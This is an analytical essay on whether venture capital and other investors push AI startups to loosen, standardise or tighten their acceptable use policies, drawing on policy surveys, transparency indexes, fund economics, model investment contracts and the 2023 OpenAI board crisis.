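# How Venture Capital Incentives Shape the Acceptable Use Policies of AI Startups

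## Acceptable use policies and venture capital

An acceptable use policy ("use policy" for short; some companies call it a usage policy) sets the contractual rules on what customers may do with a company's AI product. A typical one forbids customers from using a chatbot to write malware, harass people or design weapons, and lets the company suspend those who do. AI companies write these rules themselves. Many of them are startups that depend on venture capital, which is money that professional investors put into young private companies in return for shares they hope to sell later at a large profit. A use policy affects a company's sales, lawsuits and reputation, and therefore its investors' returns. Whether investors change what the rules allow, and in which direction, is an open question with little direct evidence.

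### Where the policy sits in the contract

Customers usually accept a use policy as part of the terms of service rather than signing it separately. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tells individual users that its terms are a contract that includes the use policy, and that anyone who uses the service agrees to them. Its terms for schools include the policy in the same way.

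Anthropic's (2024) terms for business customers using its models through Google's cloud required them to follow its policy, allowed Anthropic to update that policy, and required customers to make reasonable efforts to ensure their own users complied. This last duty is important for startups because most do not train their own models. A startup that builds a legal assistant on Claude, for example, takes on Anthropic's rules as a minimum. Its investors might prefer looser rules, but the startup would first have to negotiate them with Anthropic.

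Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is a long example of an acceptable use policy. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The policy binds everyone who submits inputs, including people who use Claude through another firm's product. It prohibits all users from certain activities, including weapons development, breaking into computer systems, tracking people without their consent, disinformation and sexually explicit content. Other uses are allowed with conditions. If a customer uses Claude to recommend a medical treatment or screen job applicants, a qualified person must normally review the recommendation first, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of a violation. The policy does not exclude any industry outright, so an arms manufacturer could presumably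 use Claude to run its payroll but not to write targeting software.

A use policy is easy to confuse with a model behaviour policy or a model card. Under a use policy like Anthropic's, a customer who asks a model to help design a rifle has broken the contract, even if the model complies. Whether it complies depends on the developer's model behaviour policy, which governs the model's own conduct and which developers implement through training and filters. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) notes that behaviour policies generally cover more than use policies; many developers, for example, train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to produce rude text. A model card is documentation that a developer publishes alongside a model. It may list weapons design as outside the intended uses, but nobody can enforce it as a contract.

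A safety commitment, unlike an acceptable use policy, is a company's public promise about its own conduct, such as testing a model, or delaying its release when it reaches a stated level of danger. Investors could influence one without affecting the other. Banning customers from making malware costs an AI company little revenue, but holding back a finished model may cost it a great deal. A company could therefore keep its entire use policy while dropping its promise to delay a release.

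Fewer AI developers publish safety commitments than acceptable use policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored the transparency of 13 developers of foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models that can be adapted to many tasks). All 13 published the uses they permit and prohibit, but only 7 published risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which they would add safety screening or decide not to release a model. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI were among the 6 that did not.

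### What developers prohibited in 2024

Klyman's study is the most detailed comparison of use policies in this literature, though it is more than two years old and several of the policies have since changed. Klyman began with an existing list of foundation model developers and searched each one's terms of service for restrictions that plausibly covered its models. If there were none, Klyman checked the licence of the developer's main model, and then any separate document that the terms or the licence made binding. This search produced 30 policies. Nineteen came from US-based developers, and 12 came from developers that let anyone download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of their main model.

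Klyman then read each policy line by line, listed every distinct prohibition, and reread every policy against the finished list. This produced a grid of 127 prohibited uses and 30 developers, with a mark wherever a developer's policy explicitly named a use in nearly the same words.

Misinformation and harassment were named most often, in 26 policies each, followed by privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children, in 21 each. More policies name misinformation than child abuse material, which Klyman takes as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. That may be right, but some developers may simply have seen no need to name child abuse material, since it is illegal almost everywhere and all 30 policies forbid illegal content.

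Agreement fell quickly after the most common prohibitions. Nine policies banned political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, 8 restricted medical advice and 7 listed weapons. The length of the lists varied even more. Anthropic listed 69 of the 127 uses, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, Writer 14, Perplexity 12 and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi 6.

These totals are a poor measure of strictness because they partly reflect how much each company itemises its prohibitions. More than 40 of the 127 categories concern content that may be illegal, so one sentence banning all unlawful use covers much of what a longer policy spells out.

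The pattern in bans on political content is more relevant to investors. Klyman describes all nine developers with such a ban as startups, while the publicly listed companies Amazon, Google and Meta had none. This is a correlation in a small sample, and it could have causes other than funding. For example, a young company may have more to fear from an election scandal. One of the nine, Midjourney, also grew without venture funding.

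Of the 30 policies, 22 included clauses that protect the developer's market position and have nothing to do with public harm. Sixteen developers barred customers from using their models to build a competing service, and another 6 barred them from training other models on the outputs. Klyman also found many models with no use policy, including Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B and xAI's Grok-1, and suggests that one reason is commercial, since a corporate client's cautious lawyers may steer it towards a model without restrictions.

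Klyman studied only companies that make foundation models and have an acceptable use policy, so the sample leaves out the far larger number of startups that build products on other firms' models.

### Text, exceptions and enforcement

A company can loosen or tighten its rules by rewriting the published text, granting exceptions to particular customers, or changing how strictly it enforces them. Outsiders see little besides the published text.

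Changes to a policy's text are easy to detect because anyone can compare the old wording with the new. In July 2024, for example, Meta changed its licence to let users train other AI models on the outputs of Llama 3.1. Klyman suggests that Meta may have done this to gain market share.

Exceptions are harder to see. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, an April 2024 post that shares its title with the longer full study, Klyman pointed out that an arms manufacturer might negotiate a custom contract with a developer whose public policy bans weapons work. Regulators and the public might still believe that the published policy applied. Anthropic is fairly open about this possibility. Its policy allows contracts that tailor the restrictions to certain governmental customers' missions and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The policy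 doesn't list which customers have such contracts or the terms.

The record on enforcement is patchy. In the 2023 edition of the transparency index, 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and 2 of 10 gave users any justification when they acted. In 2024, 10 of 14 disclosed some high-level details, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether users got a reason. These figures are better, but the index had by then begun asking companies to submit reports, which by itself brought out new information. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. That could mean that almost nobody broke the rules or that Google was not looking very hard, and the disclosure doesn't show which.

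The 2025 index has a section of five questions on use policies, and the 13 companies averaged 69% on it. Only Anthropic got full marks. Every company earned the two points for stating who may use its model and for what, which raised the average. The other three questions cover how the company enforces the policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules vary by region. Judging by the scores, the companies together earned 19 of a possible 39 points on those three.

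The same scores average about 71% for the seven companies that Wan and colleagues class as startups and 67% for the six established firms. With so few companies, this gap is too small to be meaningful. The scores don't support the idea that startups are more secretive about their use policies, but they don't measure how strict those policies are.

Some companies have become less forthcoming. In 2024 OpenAI pointed to a description of its human reviewers, automated classifiers, and escalating warnings, suspensions and bans. For its o3 model in 2025, Wan and colleagues found little more than a remark that the model can refuse to call the image generator when a prompt may violate policy. The overall index fell from 58 to about 41 out of 100, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the researchers had replaced most of the questions and changed the set of companies. Participation,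 perhaps a clearer signal, also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's summary page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

The newest figures come from the non-profit Partnership on AI, which reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports about 13 providers. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists all 13, which overlap with the companies in the index but also include Microsoft, Cohere, Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) rates progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading providers and limited among the rest. Providers do report child abuse material, but the public does not know how common other kinds of misuse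 are.

All this limits what researchers can learn about investors' influence. They can compare dated copies of a policy with the dates of funding rounds, but they would miss any investor pressure that worked through side agreements or decisions not to suspend an account, which leave hardly any public trace. An unchanged text is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. A strict text is also weak evidence of strict enforcement because, as Klyman observes, publishing a policy costs a firm nothing if it does not invest in enforcing it. Developers can barely enforce policies on downloadable models, since people can run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor use.

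### How venture capital works

A venture capital fund is a pool of money, usually with a life of about ten years, that buys shares in young private companies to sell them later at a profit. Most of the money comes from limited partners, which are institutions such as pension funds and university endowments that do not choose the investments. The partners of a management firm find the companies, decide which to invest in, negotiate the price and afterwards advise the founders. The firm commonly charges about 2% of the fund a year and keeps about 20% of the profits, called carried interest. The annual fee covers salaries and rent whether or not the investments do well. The firm's partners become rich through carried interest, which depends on selling shares for much more than they cost. The firm normally starts raising its next fund long before the current one has sold most of its holdings,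 and limited partners will want to see companies rising in value before they invest again.

A startup raises money in rounds, starting with a small seed round, then a Series A, a Series B and so on, often one to two years apart. In each round the company issues new shares at a newly negotiated price. Earlier shareholders then own a smaller percentage of the company, but they hope their stake will be worth more. Most startups spend more than they earn during these years, so their founders must often return to investors for more money.

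Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, while founders and employees hold common shares. The main financial advantage of preferred shares is that their holders are paid first when the company is sold. Suppose a fund pays $20 million for 20% of a startup. If the company later sells for $60 million, a plain 20% share would bring the fund $12 million, but a standard preference lets it take its $20 million back first. If the company sells for $500 million, the fund does better by converting to common shares and collecting 20%, or $100 million. Preferred shares often also carry veto rights over certain decisions, and sometimes a board seat.

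None of this becomes cash until there is an exit, meaning a sale of the company or a stock market listing. A founder may be content to run a profitable private company for thirty years, but the fund has to return its limited partners' money within its limited life.

Returns within a fund are extremely uneven, so one company can determine whether the fund's investors make or lose money. In a hypothetical example, a fund raises $100 million, spends $20 million on fees over ten years, and invests $4 million in each of 20 startups. Twelve fail completely, five return the amount invested ($20 million in total), two return three times that amount ($24 million in total), and one returns forty times ($160 million). The fund takes in $204 million, nearly four-fifths of it from one company. After the firm takes 20% of the $104 million profit, the limited partners receive about $183 million on their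 $100 million. Without that company, the fund would have taken in $44 million, and the limited partners would have lost more than half their money.

Real funds differ in the details, but this lopsidedness is normal because a fund can lose only what it paid for a share, while its possible gain has no limit. Partners therefore judge a startup largely by how big it could become. In this example, an investment has to grow twenty-five-fold to pay back the whole fund by itself, so a company that seems certain to double in value over ten years is hardly worth the partners' time.

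### Strategic investors and sovereign wealth funds

The largest AI companies have outgrown this model. Venture funds hold shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, but those companies now raise billions of dollars at a time, and few venture funds could provide more than a small share of that. Much of the money comes from strategic investors and sovereign wealth funds, whose incentives differ from those of a venture fund with a ten-year life.

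A strategic investor is a company that invests in a startup partly for commercial reasons, such as selling it computing power. The best-known cases are Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. Such an investor can profit from the startup's cloud spending and from offering the startup's models to other customers, even if its shares never rise in value. It may also have its own use policy, as cloud companies that distribute other developers' models do. Klyman found that these policies do not fully match the developers' policies for the same models.

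Sovereign wealth funds invest on behalf of a state. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have put money into Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's MGX into OpenAI. Sovereign funds generally have no limited partners to repay and no fixed closing date, so they can wait longer for an exit than venture funds can. But the governments that own them may have their own views about surveillance, speech or military uses of AI. Sovereign funds also overlap with venture capital, because many of them are limited partners in ordinary venture funds.

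Other startups fall outside the venture model for simpler reasons. Wan and colleagues note that DeepSeek, for instance, got its money from the Chinese hedge fund that owns it. The incentives of a classic venture fund apply most directly to smaller companies, typically ones that build on someone else's model. Researchers have paid far less attention to these companies' use policies than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

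## Why investors might weaken, standardise or strengthen a policy

Investors might loosen a startup's use policy to raise revenue, tighten it to protect the value of their shares, or make it resemble the policies of their other companies. Making policies alike can also loosen or tighten them. An investor who gave every company the same short policy would add rules at a startup that had none and remove some at a startup with a long list.

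### The weakening argument

1. Venture investors want fast growth and a large exit.
2. Restrictions on customers cost revenue, or delay it.
3. Investors can make a company change its policy.

If all three premises hold, startups with venture money will have looser rules than they would have had without it.

The best evidence that investors' appetite for growth changes what companies do comes from outside AI policy. *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital* (Aguirre, 2025) draws on more than five years of research on six startups with both social and financial goals, using about 150 interviews, company documents and long periods of observation. After taking venture money, all six shifted their attention away from the social goals and towards growth and exit. Usually nobody ordered this. Managers and staff told themselves they would return to the social goals when the company had more resources.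 One startup had planned to sell fresh food in rich areas and use the proceeds to serve poor ones. After taking venture money, its founder dropped the poor areas and told staff to judge every decision on financial grounds alone.

Another of the six, the social media software company Buffer, had taken precautions. It raised only $3.5 million, gave up about 6% of its shares, refused its investors a board seat and chose a lead investor with a stated social outlook. Buffer and its lead investor still fell out over the company's slower growth, and the founder eventually spent $3.3 million, about half the company's cash, buying out nearly all the venture investors.

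All six companies had taken outside equity, so Aguirre could not check whether growing startups without it drift in the same way. Investors also differ in what they want. At a kitchen software company that Aguirre calls Pantry Mate, management laid off the head of sustainability despite concerns from an investor with social aims. That investor then required a plan to protect the social goals. Strategic investors have their own commercial aims, but these give them no obvious reason to prefer strict rules.

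Only some restrictions cost a company much revenue. A ban on malware costs little, but a ban on military work, sexual content or political campaigning turns away paying customers. Clauses against building a rival product protect revenue. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models, but does not estimate the size of either effect.

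Investors can force a change without winning a vote, but their power to do so depends heavily on how badly the company needs their money. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes how venture firms pay out money in stages and gain leverage as the startup spends it. If existing investors refuse to join the next round, outsiders may suspect that something is wrong, so the startup cannot easily replace them.

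Weiss gives a hypothetical example in which a startup's directors care only about the public good. A safety feature would increase the social value of their product by 10 units, but unless the company releases the product at once, the investor will close it, which would produce zero social value.

- If the product is worth 5 without the feature, the directors release it. Society gets 5 instead of 15.
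- If it is worth −5 without the feature, they let the company close. Society gets nothing instead of 5.
- If it is worth −15, the feature would not make it safe enough to release anyway, so the threat changes nothing.

Even entirely public-spirited directors will give way when a less safe product is better than none. The example fits a safety feature better than a use restriction, because a feature takes time to build, while a lawyer can draft a restriction in an afternoon. It also depends on a threat that, if carried out, would cost the investor its own stake. A fund with twenty companies can absorb that loss more easily than a founder with one, but the loss would still be large compared with the benefit of deleting a paragraph from a policy.

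Founders also have leverage. Weiss notes that investors often back a startup because of its founders, so a founder's threat to leave can be as serious as an investor's threat to withhold money. Investors may have very little influence at the largest companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its planned stock market listing, a share owned by the founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so a threat to sit out the next funding round would put little pressure on the company.

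### The standardising argument

1. A venture firm backs many startups, often with the same advisers.
2. Investors and lawyers reuse checklists, forms and advice, because new ones cost time and money.
3. Startups adopt what they receive, because they have few staff and want to look respectable.

The result would be policies that resemble one another. Whether they would be strict or loose depends on the template.

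Standard documents do spread through venture capital. Weiss cites research by the law professor Robert Bartlett showing that 85% of the startup charters filed in 2022 followed a single model from the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body. But a charter sets out shareholders' rights, so investors have an obvious reason to care about its wording. They have less reason to read an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for customers. Even so, Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) reported that a group of venture capital firms was drafting "responsible AI" guidelines with the US Commerce Department, for its members and their portfolio companies.

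Startups can also share a model provider or a law firm, not only investors. Two companies that build on Claude must both pass on Anthropic's restrictions, whoever funds them. Two companies that use the same law firm may get the same policy template even if they have no investors in common.

Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, give some reason to doubt that startups really adopt what they receive. They interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American AI startups, drawing on a sociological theory that young organisations copy established ones to look legitimate to funders, regulators and others. Much of the copying they found was superficial. Founders used the same inflated language about AI with investors and clients while building quite different systems with some care. One described switching to an easier measure of accuracy when necessary,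 so that the score would start with a 9. Startups could treat a use policy the same way, publishing identical rules but enforcing them very differently.

### The strengthening argument

1. Misuse of a product destroys some of the company's value.
2. Customers, and the firms that buy startups, pay more for a company they trust.
3. A stricter policy reduces misuse or raises trust by enough to cover its cost, and investors act on this.

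Misuse can be expensive for a company, but much of the harm falls on other people. The victim of a fraud committed with a chatbot is usually not the chatbot company's customer and may never learn which model the fraudster used. The company loses value only if a court, regulator, newspaper or customer connects the harm to its product.

The evidence that trust is worth money consists largely of what investors have told organisations with a stake in the answer. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* describes an 18-month research project involving more than 200 venture and growth funds and 80 limited partners, and quotes a partner at a large venture firm who thinks AI is better suited to "move slow to move fast". Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey*, published by one of the project's organisers, found that nine in ten investors saw a financial opportunity in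 responsible AI. But the institute describes this opportunity as a new category of companies that sell tools for making AI trustworthy. An investor could invest in such a company without asking its other startups to forbid anything. Some corporate customers may also prefer fewer rules, as Klyman suggested.

The premise that a stricter policy pays for itself is the weakest of the three. A ban that nobody enforces costs almost nothing and probably prevents very little misuse. Enforcement costs money and sometimes loses customers, so it pays for itself only if its financial benefits exceed the expense and lost revenue.

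### A break-even example

Suppose a startup will be worth $500 million if it has no restriction and no scandal. A scandal would halve its value, and has a 10% chance of happening. Without the restriction, its expected value is

500 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.10) = $475 million.

The risk of scandal therefore costs shareholders $25 million, or 5% of the company's value. On these figures, they should never accept a restriction that costs more than that.

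Now suppose a restriction costs 20% of revenue, and that the company's value falls in proportion. Even if the restriction removes the risk completely, the company is worth

500 × 0.80 = $400 million,

which is $75 million less than if it had done nothing. A restriction this expensive could break even only if the scandal had at least a 40% chance to begin with.

If the restriction costs only 1%, the company is worth $495 million without a scandal. Let *q* be the chance of scandal that remains. The restriction pays for itself if

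495 × (1 − 0.5*q*) ≥ 475,

so *q* must be no more than about 8.1%. The restriction has to cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points, from 10% to 8.1%.

More generally, let *c* be the share of value the restriction costs, *L* the share a scandal would destroy, and *p* the original chance of a scandal. The necessary cut in risk is

((1 − *Lp*) / *L*) × (*c* / (1 − *c*)).

For the same scandal, a restriction costing 2% breaks even if it cuts the probability by about 3.9 percentage points, and one costing 5% breaks even only if it eliminates the entire 10-point risk. A restriction costing 20% can't break even by preventing this scandal, because it would need a cut of 47.5 points.

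The arguments for weakening and strengthening could therefore both be right about different rules in the same policy. A sensible investor would keep the bans that cost the company little and question those that cost it a lot. In practice, investors may also lean against restrictions because the accounts show the loss of a customer the same month but never show the scandals a ban prevented.

Delay can be as expensive as lost sales. Aguirre estimates that a successful venture fund needs a return of about 12% a year. At that rate, getting the same money six months later reduces its present value by about 5.5%, more than the whole scandal risk in the example. Delay is a bigger problem for safety commitments, which can hold up a release, than for most use restrictions.

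This calculation leaves out several things, starting with harm to outsiders. Suppose a restriction costs 8% and prevents the scandal entirely. Shareholders end up with $460 million instead of $475 million, a loss of $15 million. But if the scandal would also do $200 million of damage to people who could not recover their losses, removing a 10% chance of it is worth $20 million to them. Shareholders would still vote against the restriction, even though it would produce a net gain of $5 million across both groups.

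Investors also have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. If the scandal brought claims of $5 billion instead of halving the company's value, the shares would fall to zero and most of the claims would go unpaid. Shareholders would give up at most 10% of the company's value to avoid the 10% chance of this, even if the claims were $50 billion. Insurance may not cover the unpaid claims either. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

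Finally, venture investors spread their risk. A founder with most of their wealth in one company might give up more than 5% of it to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing half. A fund has less reason to do so, unless a scandal at one of its companies would damage the others.

A fund has most reason to care about restrictions at its few big winners. The hypothetical $100 million fund described earlier made $160 million from its best company. A restriction that cut that company's value by 20% would cost the fund $32 million. The same percentage loss at one of the companies that returned three times the investment would cost it $2.4 million. An investor that wants looser rules therefore has most to gain at its most successful companies, which are also the ones best able to refuse.

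### Selection, influence and other pressures

Investors influence a policy when they cause a company to adopt one it would not otherwise have had. Selection occurs when investors choose companies whose policies they already like, or when founders choose investors who share their views. Selection can produce a large difference between the policies of venture-backed and other startups, even if no company changes its policy.

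Venture-backed startups could have looser policies than other startups even if investors never changed a policy. Suppose 50 startups have loose policies and 50 have strict ones. Forty of the loose companies raise venture capital, but only 20 of the strict ones do, perhaps because their founders dislike the terms. If every company keeps its original policy, two-thirds of the venture-backed companies will have loose policies, compared with a quarter of the rest. A researcher who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that venture capital loosens policies.

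Some founders are selective about their investors. One of Winecoff and Watkins's interviewees wanted investors who shared the same values and were "not afraid to lose certain revenue" to follow them. Another had ended early talks with an investor over the exit plan. Six were hesitant about venture capital, and several startups crowdfunded instead, partly to keep control. Because Winecoff and Watkins recruited partly through mailing lists and personal contacts, their interviews can't establish how common this selectivity is.

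Selection can still affect the public. If investors put more money into permissive companies, those companies will grow faster and more people will use products with loose rules. Investors can also influence a policy without requesting a change. For example, a founder who hasn't yet met any investors might leave a ban out of the first draft because future investors might object.

Customers, governments, rivals, staff and suppliers also press companies to change their rules, and outsiders can easily mistake their pressure for that of investors. One entrepreneur in Winecoff and Watkins's study worked at a venture-backed company that had moved away from AI products she thought could save lives towards a more profitable business. She attributed the move partly to the difficulty of getting approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The founder who wanted investors with shared values had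 also turned down requests from clients. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the demand for looser rules came from a government customer.

Several groups often put pressure on a company at once. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and investors reportedly considered writing their holdings down to zero. The board reversed its decision within five days. Weiss treats this as an example of informal power overriding formal control, which seems right, but it is hard to tell how much of that power the investors held.

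### What would count as evidence

The arguments lead to different expectations, and some findings would count against each of them.

| Argument | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | After funding, companies drop or stop enforcing expensive restrictions, especially when they are short of cash | Venture-backed companies keep expensive restrictions as often as similar companies without venture money |
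| Standardising | Startups that share an investor have unusually similar policies | The similarity disappears among startups with the same lawyers and model supplier |
| Strengthening | Companies add cheap restrictions and enforce them better, especially before a sale or a large corporate contract | Investors show no interest in misuse until a scandal has happened |

The most direct evidence of investor influence would be a documented request from an investor, in an email, board minutes, a contract or court testimony. It would be stronger if it also showed that the company had intended to do something else. Aguirre's study describes open pressure at a startup that hoped to build a more democratic internet, partly through cryptocurrency. The founder and investors deadlocked over the startup's social aims almost immediately. But the account comes only from one participant's interview and email,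 and the dispute was not about a use policy.

Public statements by investors are much weaker evidence. Adekoya (2025), a literature review covering four American venture firms, concludes that profit often outweighs voluntary safety measures, but acknowledges inferring this from public statements and lobbying rather than internal data. The firms' investments are also inconclusive. Adekoya notes that a partner at one of the four, Andreessen Horowitz, sits on the board of Mistral, which published no risk thresholds in the 2025 transparency index. The same firm helped fund Safe Superintelligence, whose stated mission is to develop very powerful AI safely.

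A policy change soon after a funding round is weak evidence of investor influence too, because both events are common. Suppose a startup raises money every 18 months and revises its policy three times in that period, at random moments. Each revision has a one-in-six chance of falling in the three months after a round, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%. Among 30 such startups, about 13 would revise their policy in the three months after a round even if investors had no influence on it.

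A startup that rewrites its acceptable use policy after raising money may be responding to something other than its investors. Startups often launch products, hire their first lawyer and enter new countries after a funding round, and any of these could lead to a rewrite. Investors may also influence a policy before the round, if a founder expects them to check it and rewrites it in advance. A researcher who looked only at the months after the round would miss that effect.

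The timing of a policy change is better evidence of investor influence when the change matches something the new investor is known to want, and when similar startups that raised money elsewhere at the same time did not make it. Comparing venture-backed startups with others avoids the problem of coincidence, but the two groups may have differed before the funding. To rule that out, researchers would need companies that were alike before they raised money, or an event that gave some of them funding for reasons unrelated to their policies.

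## Investors' legal rights, company structure and safety commitments

The argument that venture capital weakens acceptable use policies assumes that investors can make a company change them. Investors' standard contracts give them a say over a startup's directors, finances and sale, but not over its rules for customers. To change those rules, they mostly have to act indirectly, such as by replacing the chief executive or declining to invest more.

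### Board seats and votes

A company's board hires and fires the chief executive and approves major strategy. Investors who control the board could therefore pressure the chief executive to rewrite a use policy. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, measured how often investors have that control. They counted the board seats reserved for investors, for founders, and for outsiders acceptable to both in the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999.

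Investors held a majority of board seats after 25% of the investments, and founders did after 14%. In the other 61%, neither side had a majority, so the outside directors could decide a dispute. After a company's first round of venture funding, investors had a majority in only 12% of cases.

Investors had more control over shareholder votes, which decide matters such as large acquisitions and the election of directors. They held a voting majority in 53% of cases if the managers met all their targets and stayed long enough to earn their shares, and in 69% if the managers did not. In 18% of cases, investors would take control of the board if the company did badly, and one contract gave them voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed level.

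About 95% of the investments had a clause that automatically turned preferred shares into common shares when the company listed on the stock market, typically at a price at least three times what the investors had paid. Investors then lost their special rights. They therefore have more legal power at struggling companies than at the few big winners, where a fund has the most to gain from looser rules.

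These contracts are more than 25 years old and come from venture firms that Kaplan and Stromberg already had a relationship with. The figures also count all the investors in a company as one bloc, but the typical company had several, so a fund that wanted to drop a restriction would have had to persuade the others.

### The list of vetoes

Even without a majority, investors can also use protective provisions, which let preferred shareholders veto a list of specified company decisions. The widely copied model documents from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) are the best guide to what these lists normally contain.

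The September 2023 version of NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, its model charter, requires preferred shareholders' consent before a company can:

- close down, merge or sell itself
- change its charter or bylaws
- issue new shares that rank equally with theirs or higher
- buy back shares or pay dividends
- create or enlarge a share plan for staff
- borrow above a set amount
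- set up a subsidiary that it does not wholly own
- change the size of the board
- issue cryptocurrency tokens.

Nearly every item on the list protects the investors' money or their priority in being paid. The list does not include acceptable use policies, safety testing or product releases.

A second model document, the investors' rights agreement, has come closer to giving investors control over acceptable use policies. The NVCA (2024) version had an optional list of decisions that needed the approval of directors chosen by the investors, including hiring, firing and paying executives, material changes to the annual budget, sales of important technology, and strategic deals worth more than about $1 million. A startup that wanted to double its misuse-detection team halfway through the year might have needed these directors to approve the budget change. Investors could therefore affect how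 strictly a company enforced its policy, even though they had no say over the text.

Earlier versions of the same list also covered changing the company's principal business and entering new lines of business. A startup that dropped its ban on military customers could arguably have triggered either provision. The drafters replaced both with the budget test because they found the old wording ambiguous.

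The October 2025 agreement omits the whole list. Investors can still ask for such a veto, but a Delaware court has held that a requirement for a particular director's consent is valid only if it is in the company's charter, according to JD Supra, a legal news service.

Investors can also require a startup to adopt policies. The October 2025 agreement from NVCA (2025) has an annex of seven example policies that a company must put to its board within 60 to 180 days of the investment. They cover cash management, staff conduct, harassment and discrimination, diversity and responsible governance, the hiring of executives and directors, bribery, and cybersecurity. None covers AI or what customers may do with the product, although the drafters invite the parties to adapt the list to the company's business.

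The drafters could require an acceptable use policy by adding one line to the annex, and they have added topics before when investors were worried about them. JD Supra reported that an earlier update introduced the veto over cryptocurrency tokens and a requirement for an anti-harassment policy. Nearly three years after ChatGPT launched, the drafters had added nothing similar for AI. This suggests that investors in general did not see use policies as something to control by contract. It is weaker evidence about any particular investor, because signed contracts can depart from the model contract and investors often add private side letters.

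If an AI startup's use policy ever became subject to a veto, it would matter a good deal whether the investors themselves or their directors held that veto. A director must act in the interests of the company and all its shareholders, even if an investor chose that director, while a shareholder can generally use a veto for its own financial benefit.

### Staged payments and the next round

In nearly 15% of the investments that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, investors paid only part of the promised sum at first, and the rest depended on the company's later performance or actions. In two cases they paid only 5% up front. The NVCA documents of October 2025 include ready-made terms for paying in stages, tied to dates or milestones.

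A funding milestone can put pressure on a use policy even if nobody mentions the policy. Suppose investors have agreed to give a startup another $10 million if its annual revenue reaches $2 million by December. In November its revenue is $1.8 million, and a customer offers $300,000 a year for a use that the policy forbids. Refusing the customer would cost the startup not only the $300,000 a year but possibly the $10 million as well.

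Investors have similar power in the next funding round. The NVCA agreement lets larger investors buy enough of any new shares to keep their percentage of the company, but doesn't require them to. The drafters note that this right gives investors a negotiating position in future rounds.

Founders can limit this power in advance. The NVCA charter includes an optional "pay-to-play" clause, which converts some or all of an investor's preferred shares into common shares if the investor puts too little into a later round. The investor would then lose its vetoes and its right to be paid first, which gives it a strong reason not to withhold money over a use policy.

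### Altman's return to OpenAI

The investors in OpenAI had almost none of these rights in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors. Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz all held stakes, most of them bought that April at a valuation of $29 billion. According to Fortune (2023), the purchase gave them a share of future profits but "limited leverage" and no control.

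OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Sunday, Microsoft, Thrive, Tiger Global and others were working to bring him back, according to *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023). Some investors considered suing, though it was unclear what they could allege.

Thrive was about to lead a purchase of shares from OpenAI's employees, which gave it more useful leverage than a lawsuit. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors Led by Thrive Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported that the deal valued OpenAI at $86 billion, nearly three times the April figure. NDTV's *OpenAI Investors Press Company's Board To Bring Back Sam Altman As CEO* reported that Thrive had not yet sent the money and had told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what it did next. Employees who had hoped to sell shares therefore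 had a financial reason to want Altman back. We don't know how many acted on it, and many were probably loyal to him anyway.

Microsoft announced late on Sunday that it would hire Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and their colleagues. It was also willing to see the two return to OpenAI if the board resigned and the company changed its governance to prevent a repeat.

The best evidence that this worked is testimony from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us". She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand reinstatement, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*.

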